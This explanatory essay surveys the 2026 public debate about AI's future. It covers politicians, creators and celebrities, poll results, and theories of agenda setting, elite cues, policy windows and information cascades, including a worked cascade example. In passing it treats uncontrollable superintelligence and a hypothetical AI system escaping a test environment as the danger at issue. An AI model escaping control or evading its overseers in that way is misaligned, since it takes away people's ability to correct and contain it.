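# Public figures in the debate about AI's future, and how AI policy gets attention

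## Who speaks about AI's future, and what is in dispute

The debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how powerful AI should become, how quickly, and who should decide. For most of the 2010s, it mostly involved researchers, technology executives, donors and a few officials. By December 2026, US senators, documentary makers and YouTube presenters had joined in, and campaign groups were paying to recruit more people like them. Supporters think lawmakers will not act on a danger that voters rarely hear about. Some people who share their fears dislike the method because they expect a popular campaign to neglect the main danger and erode the credibility that experts have built.

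Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think superintelligence would pose an existential risk because its builders might be unable to control it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have warned that AI could cause human extinction.

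Specialists disagree about this. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, spring 2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They thought the forecasts overrated existing technology and underrated the complexity of the real world. The mood had shifted somewhat by October, when *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described leaders of the most advanced AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

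### The speakers

AI scientists and company leaders speak from knowledge of the technology, and other speakers cite them to add authority to their own arguments. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) lists the people whom Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned to cite in a speech that December. They included Hinton, Bengio, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk of xAI. The public may respond differently to scientists and executives. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of US adults from September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That question did not measure how people would regard a university scientist who gave the same warning.

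Celebrities are famous for something other than AI, such as acting, music or sport. They usually have no expertise in AI, but they can reach people who weren't looking for news about it. Online creators, who post for a following on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or similar platforms, tend to be less widely known but in more regular contact with their audience. Some of those audiences have little connection to the AI world. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her followers were women, many of them from the African diaspora. Religious leaders speak on moral grounds to congregations that may not follow technology news or politics.

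Elected politicians differ from the other speakers because they can also act, by introducing bills, calling witnesses and voting. Younger candidates and officials are part of this group, but they have the added claim that they will live longest with whatever governments decide now. The fairness of that claim doesn't settle whether it persuades people.

In practice, different kinds of speakers appear together. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, appeared in a viral video with Senator Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, and advised online creators at an event in Berkeley, California. If viewers of the Sanders video changed their minds, Ladish, Sanders or the platform's recommendation system could be responsible. Researchers who study persuasion therefore try to separate the effect of the messenger, the person or organization delivering a message,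 from the effect of what the message says.

They also have to isolate the framing, which is the aspect under which an issue is presented, such as jobs, rivalry with China, ethics or extinction. Sanders alone has used several frames. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, recounts that Sanders's office warned in October 2025 that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million US jobs, and that his plan in summer 2026 was for the government to hold a share of AI companies and use it to fund yearly payments of $1,000 to Americans. By December his argument extended to human survival. If an audience ignored the jobs report but paid attention to the survival speech, it would have responded to a new frame from the same speaker. A test that changes the speaker and the frame together cannot show which one caused the response.

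### Four things a speaker might change

The simplest effect is on how many people notice the issue. By spring 2026 the trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube, and a single paid collaboration with a creator had brought ControlAI, a British campaign group, 1.6 million. View counts show how often a video was played, but they are a poor guide to what viewers thought afterwards, or even to what the presenter thinks. Hank Green, a well-known science presenter on YouTube, made a paid episode with ControlAI. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes how superintelligence could end humanity. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards finding that idea silly.

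A speaker might also change what people believe. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, though nearly half of those were only "somewhat" concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. So the 73% figure is not evidence that the public has accepted the case about uncontrollable machines.

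Although people fear AI's dangers, most do not support stopping its development, as the most worried campaigners propose. Of the same respondents, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Fewer supported stronger measures, with 47% preferring that companies slow down and 30% wanting them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, also found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but opposed stopping it.

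Finally, public attention does not always change what lawmakers do, as Sanders's own history shows. In December 2010 he spoke on the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours against extending tax cuts that favoured the rich. The speech gave him a national reputation and was later published as a book, but the tax deal passed, and the president signed it about a week after the speech.

These effects need not come in order. Lawmakers sometimes act on matters that hardly any voter follows, and a lobbyist or a trusted adviser can bring that about without a public audience. An advocate can also win over the public on the substance and still lose, because voters care more about other things. How important people think an issue is relative to others is called its salience, which is distinct from what they think should happen about it.

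The 2026 midterm elections illustrate the gap. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes the head of an advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI, on the group's own pre-election poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Respondents could agree with that without ranking AI safety above any other issue. When PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy. Senior congressional staffers had expected similar priorities. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living and 6% picked AI or data centres.

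That 6% is a guess by staffers, made months before the alarm about AI in September, and a national ranking can hide strong feelings about local issues. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November. Those voters were concerned with local construction rather than the risk of extinction, so a campaigner cannot assume they support action on both.

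Agenda setting is the process by which the media, the public or lawmakers come to treat some issues, and not others, as important. A speaker can make an issue seem more important without changing anyone's opinion about the remedy. For AI safety standards, which 86% of adults already support, that could be more useful than trying to change opinions.

A speaker may also affect the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold in public. There are signs that it widened in 2026. Curi describes a superintelligence ban as gaining ground among rising progressives, and notes that Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, has backed similar proposals. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, asked Congress to act decisively on automated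 AI research, in which AI systems build better AI. It described the potential threat as one to the world. These examples don't show what widened the window, which may have been public figures, AI accidents, or politicians reading polls.

### From quiet persuasion to open campaigning

The people most worried about superintelligence avoided a popular audience for years. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer that argues for a broader movement, describes a discussion confined to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that rich technology donors also focused on leading institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants and nonprofit groups meant to get those institutions to treat AI as a serious existential risk. This spending trained people who found jobs in AI companies,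 universities, think tanks and the federal government. Much of the early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

One reason for the quiet was the fear that if the world heard a technology could bring enormous power, some people would race to build it first. The worry had some basis. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which set out the dangers, became a bestseller and, according to Transformer, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies. Another reason was efficiency, since a closed meeting or a long technical post seemed to influence the people who draft policy more than a mass media appearance would.

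Advocates also feared that if they took up ordinary concerns about AI, such as jobs or children's safety, the resulting laws would leave out existential risk. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still holds a version of this view. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. In his view, measures that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy. He concedes that the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else is huge, and that he has no solution to it.

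By the mid-2020s the quiet approach had critics inside the field. In a survey on the community's mistakes from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly about overly theoretical argument and insularity. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, pointed out that when people raise funds and make deals in private, it can be hard for outsiders to tell sincere concern from a pursuit of power. The public had not absorbed the message. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI.

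Opponents were also organising. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs, reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed a total of $140 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would address AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that showed up would shape the result.

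The turn to the public was visible by 2025 and obvious by 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the field, had already predicted in a 2023 *TIME* article that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone. He then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who toured to promote it. In February 2026 they hosted Senator Sanders at the institute. In March Soares spoke at a protest of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's San Francisco office.

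Funders invested more in creators than in street protest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funded 30 media projects within about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation met this condition as well as videos about catastrophe, so even the new public campaigners have not settled how much of their message should be about extinction. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which Leicht would see as confirming his fears.

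### The politics in early December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can legally declare one, and no vote followed. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, when Roll Call covered it in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Warnings from Anthropic insiders also alarmed Congress that month, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little common ground on whether or how to intervene.

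The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They planned to introduce many AI bills from January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican-led Congress had declined to pass restrictions. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law would still have to survive a veto. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, which may leave more room than usual for people from outside party politics to be heard.

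Those speakers address different audiences. A creator with millions of followers may do nothing to persuade a committee chair, and a scientist the chair trusts may be unknown to the voters who could make the chair care about the issue. Evidence of influence therefore has to be judged for a particular speaker, audience and goal.

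## Theories of how an issue wins attention

Most people know about the dangers of advanced AI only secondhand, from news reports, videos, acquaintances or politicians. Researchers have studied how such information spreads since the 1940s, and they disagree about which of these sources matters most. Their theories also differ on what a famous person can achieve by speaking about AI, and according to some theories, fame hardly matters.

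### News coverage and public priorities

The classic study of agenda setting, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), took place during the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked the voters what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention each issue received in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all the town's political news.

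The voters' priorities closely matched the coverage, with correlations of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Voters who leaned towards a candidate usually had priorities closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side, which suggests that they weren't just picking up their party's favourite topics. McCombs and Shaw took this as support for the political scientist Bernard Cohen's idea that the press has more power over which subjects people think about than over their opinions.

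The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare a handful of issues at one moment and treat the voters as a group, so they cannot show that coverage changed anyone's mind. McCombs and Shaw admitted that the correlations were not proof, but they argued against two other explanations. The first was that voters and journalists were reacting separately to the same events. They replied that few voters saw the campaign except through the media. The second was that editors were giving readers what they wanted. They replied that other studies had found that journalists and readers differed sharply over what counted as news. Both replies are weaker for AI in 2026, because people use chatbots themselves, some live near a data centre, and online platforms choose what to show partly by what the audience watches.

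If the theory holds, a famous person can make AI a more prominent issue by generating news coverage, and it matters little who the person is. An actor and a Nobel laureate who generate the same amount of coverage should have about the same effect, and that effect should fade when the coverage stops.

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers later widened the theory, shifting from studying which issues are prominent to studying which attributes of an issue are prominent. This brought their work closer to research on framing. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning US outlets gave most prominence to malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental harms. A general warning about AI could therefore reinforce different worries in different audiences.

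### Trusted acquaintances and party leaders

Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld thought the media's influence depended on conversation. For *Personal Influence* (1955), they used interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, to try to trace who had influenced whom on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders, people whose acquaintances turn to them for advice, at every social level. These leaders usually influenced others on only one subject, so a woman whose friends copied her clothes might not influence their politics. Katz and Lazarsfeld proposed that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else.

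A film star's warning about AI would then matter mainly if it reached the colleague or relative whom others ask about computers. Online creators are a partial exception. Janet Oganah's TikTok followers come to her for videos about AI and work, so she resembles an adviser. But a creator with a million followers doesn't know the people they influence, as the opinion leaders in Decatur did.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people don't have fixed opinions about policy, and that they answer pollsters based on whatever considerations come to mind, which come largely from political elites. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to their own opinion.

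For a message to change someone's mind, the person has to receive it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting and rejecting those that clash with their loyalties. In an invented example, a message reaches 20% of inattentive people, 50% of moderately attentive people and 90% of very attentive people. Of those it reaches, 80%, 60% and 20% accept it. Multiplying the two rates shows that 16%, 30% and 18% of each group change their minds, with the share highest among the moderately attentive.

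The pattern depends on whether leaders agree. Zaller found that while leaders of both parties supported the Vietnam War, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives tended to support it too. Once liberal leaders turned against it, attentive liberals followed them and split from attentive conservatives. On this account, a speaker's party matters more than fame. A warning from Bernie Sanders should persuade attentive Democrats and may put off attentive Republicans, while joint warnings from both parties would give neither group a partisan reason to resist. Since so many Americans side with neither party on AI policy, partisan cues are probably still weaker on AI than on older issues.

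### Why policy changes in bursts

These theories concern public opinion. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain what happens inside government, using interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The political stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government.

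A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Campaigners who start drafting a bill only when a window opens are probably too late. Kingdon thought that visible figures such as presidents and members of Congress largely determine which subjects government takes up, while little-known specialists determine which solutions it considers. A celebrity could help to open a window but would contribute little to the content of the bill.

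Concern about an issue does not always lead to specific policies. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 US federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in general terms but seldom turned it into specific policies. Schiff suggests this may be because the available proposals did not seem technically feasible or compatible with US policymakers' values.

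Some policy windows open because of a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is rare, that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore can't prepare their account before critics hear the news.

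An event alone may not be enough to change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped to end a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, but lawmakers already had proposals and environmental groups were ready to press for them. Where nobody has organised around a problem, a disaster may bring relief money but little reform. A famous person would therefore be most useful just after an AI accident, explaining what it means to people who are already paying attention. The theory is hard to apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to pass laws afterwards. Campaigners have to persuade people that a smaller accident, such as an AI system escaping from a test environment, is a sign of the larger danger.

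Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most subjects stays stable for years because a small group of officials, companies and experts controls it, helped by a favourable public image of what they do. Critics fail to change policy until that image weakens. They can then take the issue to courts, state governments or other congressional committees. Each success attracts more critics, so policy changes suddenly after a long period of stability.

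Nuclear power was one of their main cases. Americans had once associated it with cheap energy and progress, and a friendly joint committee of Congress oversaw it. News coverage then turned towards the dangers of nuclear power, and critics pressed their case outside the committee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, two years before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident hastened a decline that earlier changes had already started.

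The average effect of celebrity advocacy could therefore be misleading. Nineteen appeals might achieve nothing and the twentieth might coincide with a large change, even if the twentieth speaker is no more persuasive than the others. It would be equally wrong to credit that speaker with the whole change or to conclude from the first nineteen appeals that advocacy never works.

### When people believe what others seem to believe

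A cascade is a chain in which people adopt a belief or take an action because they see that others have, regardless of their own evidence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combined this idea with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. As more people talk about a danger, examples become easier to recall and the danger seems more plausible, so still more people talk about it.

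People join an availability cascade either because they lack good information and assume that others know more, or because they have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists who try to start these cascades availability entrepreneurs. Many of them sincerely believe their warnings, partly because everyone around them does. A cascade can also stay within one group, including a group of activists, so strong agreement among people who work on AI safety, or among people who dismiss the danger, is weak evidence that they are right.

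Their example involving a celebrity is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim, and Meryl Streep founded a campaign group against pesticides. Demand for apples collapsed, and by the end of the year the manufacturer had agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States. Government scientists put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000.

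Kuran and Sunstein regard the episode as a harmful overreaction, though they cite scientists who defended the case against Alar. It isn't clear how much Streep contributed, because she was one voice in a large campaign. The environmental group had planned for the message to reach consumers repeatedly through many outlets. Officials also had a reason to go along with the campaign, since none wanted to seem careless about children's health.

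Kuran and Sunstein do not think cascades are always bad. People may privately worry about a real danger but say nothing because they expect ridicule. A famous person who speaks first can make it easier for them to speak up. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that a cascade may have helped spread a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee. Lichtenberg also notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

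### An information cascade in numbers

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a simple model to show that a cascade doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest.

Suppose a claim about AI is equally likely to be true or false. People decide one at a time whether to endorse or reject it. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the right answer with probability 0.7. They can see what earlier people chose but not the evidence behind those choices. Everyone wants to be right and follows their own signal if the evidence is tied.

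Ava decides first and follows her signal. Ben can work out her signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied at one signal each, and he follows his own. Either way, his choice also reveals his signal.

Now suppose that both endorse the claim, and it is Chloe's turn. She knows that Ava and Ben each had a favourable signal. Each of these signals multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%. If Chloe's own signal is unfavourable, it multiplies the odds by 3/7, lowering them to 7:3, or 70%, so she should still endorse the claim.

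Since Chloe would endorse the claim whatever her signal was, Dev learns nothing about her evidence from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he endorses the claim too, as does everyone after him. If Ava and Ben both reject the claim, everyone after them rejects it for the same reason.

If Ava and Ben make different choices, their signals cancel out and Chloe chooses as if she were first. The two matching choices therefore have to follow a tie. After one endorsement and two rejections, rejections lead by only one, so the next person's signal can still affect their choice.

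If the claim is true, the first two people can have these signals:

| Signals | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone later endorses the true claim |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone later rejects the true claim |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The evidence is tied and the process restarts |

Each restart has the same probabilities, so the process ends in a correct or a mistaken cascade in the ratio 49 to 9. The crowd ends up wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The calculation for a false claim is the same, with mistaken endorsement in place of mistaken rejection. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people choose without starting one is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

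The cascade's 16% error rate is lower than the 30% each person would have alone, but it stays at 16% however many people join. Five people who showed one another their signals and went with the majority would do about as well, and 25 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The result depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed they toss a coin, which raises the error rate to about 25%, because Ben might repeat Ava's choice when his own signal contradicts it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that a slightly overconfident Ben would help everyone after him, because he would reveal his own signal by trusting it.

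Respected experts can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ava's evidence is slightly better than their own. Ben will copy her even when his evidence disagrees, and so will everyone else. The crowd then relies on her evidence alone and is wrong almost 30% of the time. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

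This effect depends on expertise. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that people may reasonably copy the basketball player LeBron James's choice of sports shoes, but have less reason to follow his endorsement of an unrelated product. By the same logic, an actor's opinion of AI should not start a cascade, but it could start one based on no evidence if people mistake fame for knowledge.

Cascades of this kind are fragile because people are still relying on a lead of two signals, however many endorsements there have been. If one piece of contrary evidence as good as a single private signal becomes public, the lead falls to one, and the next person goes back to considering their own evidence. Conformity from fear of disapproval, by contrast, gets harder to resist as the crowd grows.

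### What a long list of signatures shows

If Ava and Ben sign an open letter first and 998 others then add their names, the later names add no evidence in the model that the letter's claim is true. A reader who sees all 1,000 signatures should be about 84% confident in the claim, the same as Chloe was after seeing the first two.

A long list of names may still be useful to the campaign. It attracts reporters, and it can create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who was privately worried can see that many colleagues are worried too, and that they also know they aren't alone, which makes speaking up less risky. A politician may also find it safer to raise the subject, even if they learned nothing about AI from the list.

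Real signers do not behave quite like Ava and Ben. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The sample was small and those who replied may not have been typical, but their answers show several problems with treating signatures as votes.

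The model assumes that each person sees all the earlier choices. But the institute had privately approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, when there was no public list of signers to follow. Unless it told them who had already agreed, many of these early signers made their decisions independently, and their signatures could be stronger evidence than the model suggests.

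It also assumes that people who endorse a claim think it is probably true. But the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Most of the signers they heard from didn't foresee the apocalyptic outcomes it described, and almost none had much hope of a pause. They wanted to warn the public, prompt regulators to act, or give companies an excuse to slow down. Their signatures are good evidence that they were worried about the pace of AI development, but not that they expected human extinction.

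Signature lists are also weaker evidence than the choices in the model, because a published letter lists only the people who agreed, whereas Ava's successors would have seen her refuse. A thousand signatures are stronger evidence if the organisers asked 1,100 people than if they asked 100,000. The signers' judgments may not be independent either, since researchers who have read the same papers and worked in the same laboratories can share the same mistake.

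Unlike the people in the model, experts can also explain their reasons. When everyone can see everyone else's signals, a large enough group almost always reaches the right answer. Detailed answers also help, because a change from 20% to 15% reveals evidence that a yes-or-no answer would hide. A survey could ask experts separately for a probability, then publish their reasons and the number who declined to answer. It would be more informative about the danger than an open letter with the same number of names, but it would probably get less publicity.

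### Whether politicians lead the public or follow it

The theories disagree most about the direction of influence. In Zaller's account, political leaders usually move first and their supporters follow. Kuran and Sunstein describe officials giving way to public pressure that activists have stirred up. McCombs and Shaw argue that the news influences the public, but their study didn't test whether voters' priorities then affected government. Kingdon doubted that the media had much independent influence on government, and thought reporters mostly covered what officials were already doing. Birkland's focusing events reach the public and politicians at the same time, so neither has to lead the other.

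These differences affect how a campaign should spend its money. If Zaller is right, persuading a few senators from each party should do more than reaching millions of viewers. If politicians follow the public, reaching viewers matters more, especially those in the districts of undecided lawmakers.

Researchers can use polls, news archives and lawmakers' statements to see what changed first. Zaller's theory predicts that leaders will change their position before the public does, and that opinion will change most among their supporters who follow politics closely. If the public leads, concern should rise before politicians speak, including among people who couldn't say where their party stands. Lawmakers from the places where concern rose most should then be the first to act. If public concern and politicians' statements both jumped immediately after an accident, that would support Birkland's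 theory.

Anonymous polls can help detect social pressure. If people express much more alarm under their own names than anonymously, some of the apparent agreement comes from a wish to fit in. Similar answers in both settings would suggest they were persuaded, though they could still be wrong.

The order in which politicians and voters change their views can mislead researchers about who influenced whom, because politicians try to anticipate voters. A senator who hears complaints about a data centre at town meetings may denounce AI companies months before a national poll shows any change. The senator would then appear to have led the public while following it. To rule this out, researchers need to run experiments in which they tell randomly chosen voters where a leader stands and see whether their opinions move, or tell randomly chosen lawmakers what their voters think and see whether they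 act differently.

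## The arguments for and against recruiting famous people

### Reach

The simplest argument for recruiting famous people is that they have large audiences. *Targeting Celebrities to Spread Effective Altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the idea that if someone with 50,000 Twitter followers takes up a cause, 50,000 people may hear of it. It cites as a precedent the Church of Scientology, which has courted celebrities since about 1955 and has between 40,000 and 200,000 members. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how many of those members would have joined anyway, and even the higher figure is small for 70 years of effort. The post favours semi-famous people, who have time for long conversations and background reading, over stars who get more messages than they can handle.

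One commenter estimated the engagement and price of sponsored posts for two Instagram accounts. Justin Bieber had 233 million followers, an engagement rate of 0.18% and a price of at least $464,000 per post. The Physics Girl, a science presenter, had about 146,000 followers, an engagement rate of 3.51% and a price of at least $440. At those rates, a post by Bieber would get about 419,000 reactions at $1.11 each, and a post by the Physics Girl would get about 5,100 at 9 cents each. However, a reaction may be no more than a like, and a campaign would need about 80 presenters like her to match Bieber's total.

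In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues more fully for reaching a mass audience. Ruthenis thinks AI researchers, officials and people who argue about AI online have already chosen sides. The public expresses worry about AI in polls, but many people assume that programmers write and understand everything a chatbot does. Ruthenis cites research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. Comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts could therefore reach people who are still open to the argument, and those people would pressure politicians.

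The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has tried to inform the public since 2021, agreed with Ruthenis about the audience but preferred a different speaker, citing the group's research, which suggested that a leading AI professor on a trusted outlet works best. Another commenter warned that many workers had bosses who raised their targets because of AI tools that didn't work, and that anyone who talks about rapid AI progress sounds like the boss to those workers.

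The case for reach depends on whether the audience would have missed the warning otherwise, and whether they remember it a few weeks later.

### Permission to speak

Some campaigners care more about making it easier for people who are already worried to say so than about informing people. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, gives this as its purpose in the preamble.

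Nate Soares thinks people who work on AI policy add to the silence by being timid. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest suggestion from the other guests was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about a process that could start within three years and end with superintelligence wiping out humanity. Soares believes that people who sound ashamed of a concern teach their listeners to treat it as shameful.

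He also points to the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals, and five praised the book strongly. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but none would endorse it publicly. Politicians who were hiding their fears would behave this way, but these members may just have been polite to an author.

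None of this shows that an actor would help. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the musician will.i.am and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the signers. Mullen's signature would probably do more than will.i.am's to reassure a senator who fears looking foolish.

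Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive because enforcing the ban it calls for might require a global body with enormous power, which few people would accept. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sides with Tegmark and signed the statement, but he regrets having welcomed the institute's 2023 pause letter. Opponents have used that letter ever since to mock anyone who raises the danger, as if they had all wanted a pause, so a public statement can also make it harder to speak up.

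The permission argument holds only if many people are worried but keep quiet to protect their reputations. If most of those who keep quiet are unconvinced or busy with other things, a famous signer does not address their reason for staying silent.

### Allies from both parties

O'Brien reports that the organisers of the 2025 statement included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's movement. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. If Zaller is right about elite cues, such a list gives neither side a partisan reason to resist the statement.

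Leicht, who opposes popular campaigning, gives the best example in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it out. Leicht thinks this worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He also says the campaign group PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. The episode is good evidence that an unexpected ally can matter, but weaker evidence that a safety group can recruit one.

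These alliances are also weak. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who study superintelligence. They might agree that AI companies need restraining but disagree about a particular bill. A politically mixed list of names can also alienate both sides. A conservative who sees Bannon's name next to Rice's might be put off by hers rather than reassured by his.

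### Who is entitled to a say

Other supporters argue that people should have a say in decisions about AI because they will live with the results, whether or not they persuade anyone. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complaining that no AI developer has asked humanity whether its work is OK. *Raising the voices that actually count*, a forum post, criticises people who work on AI risk for expecting newcomers to spend hours educating themselves before taking part.

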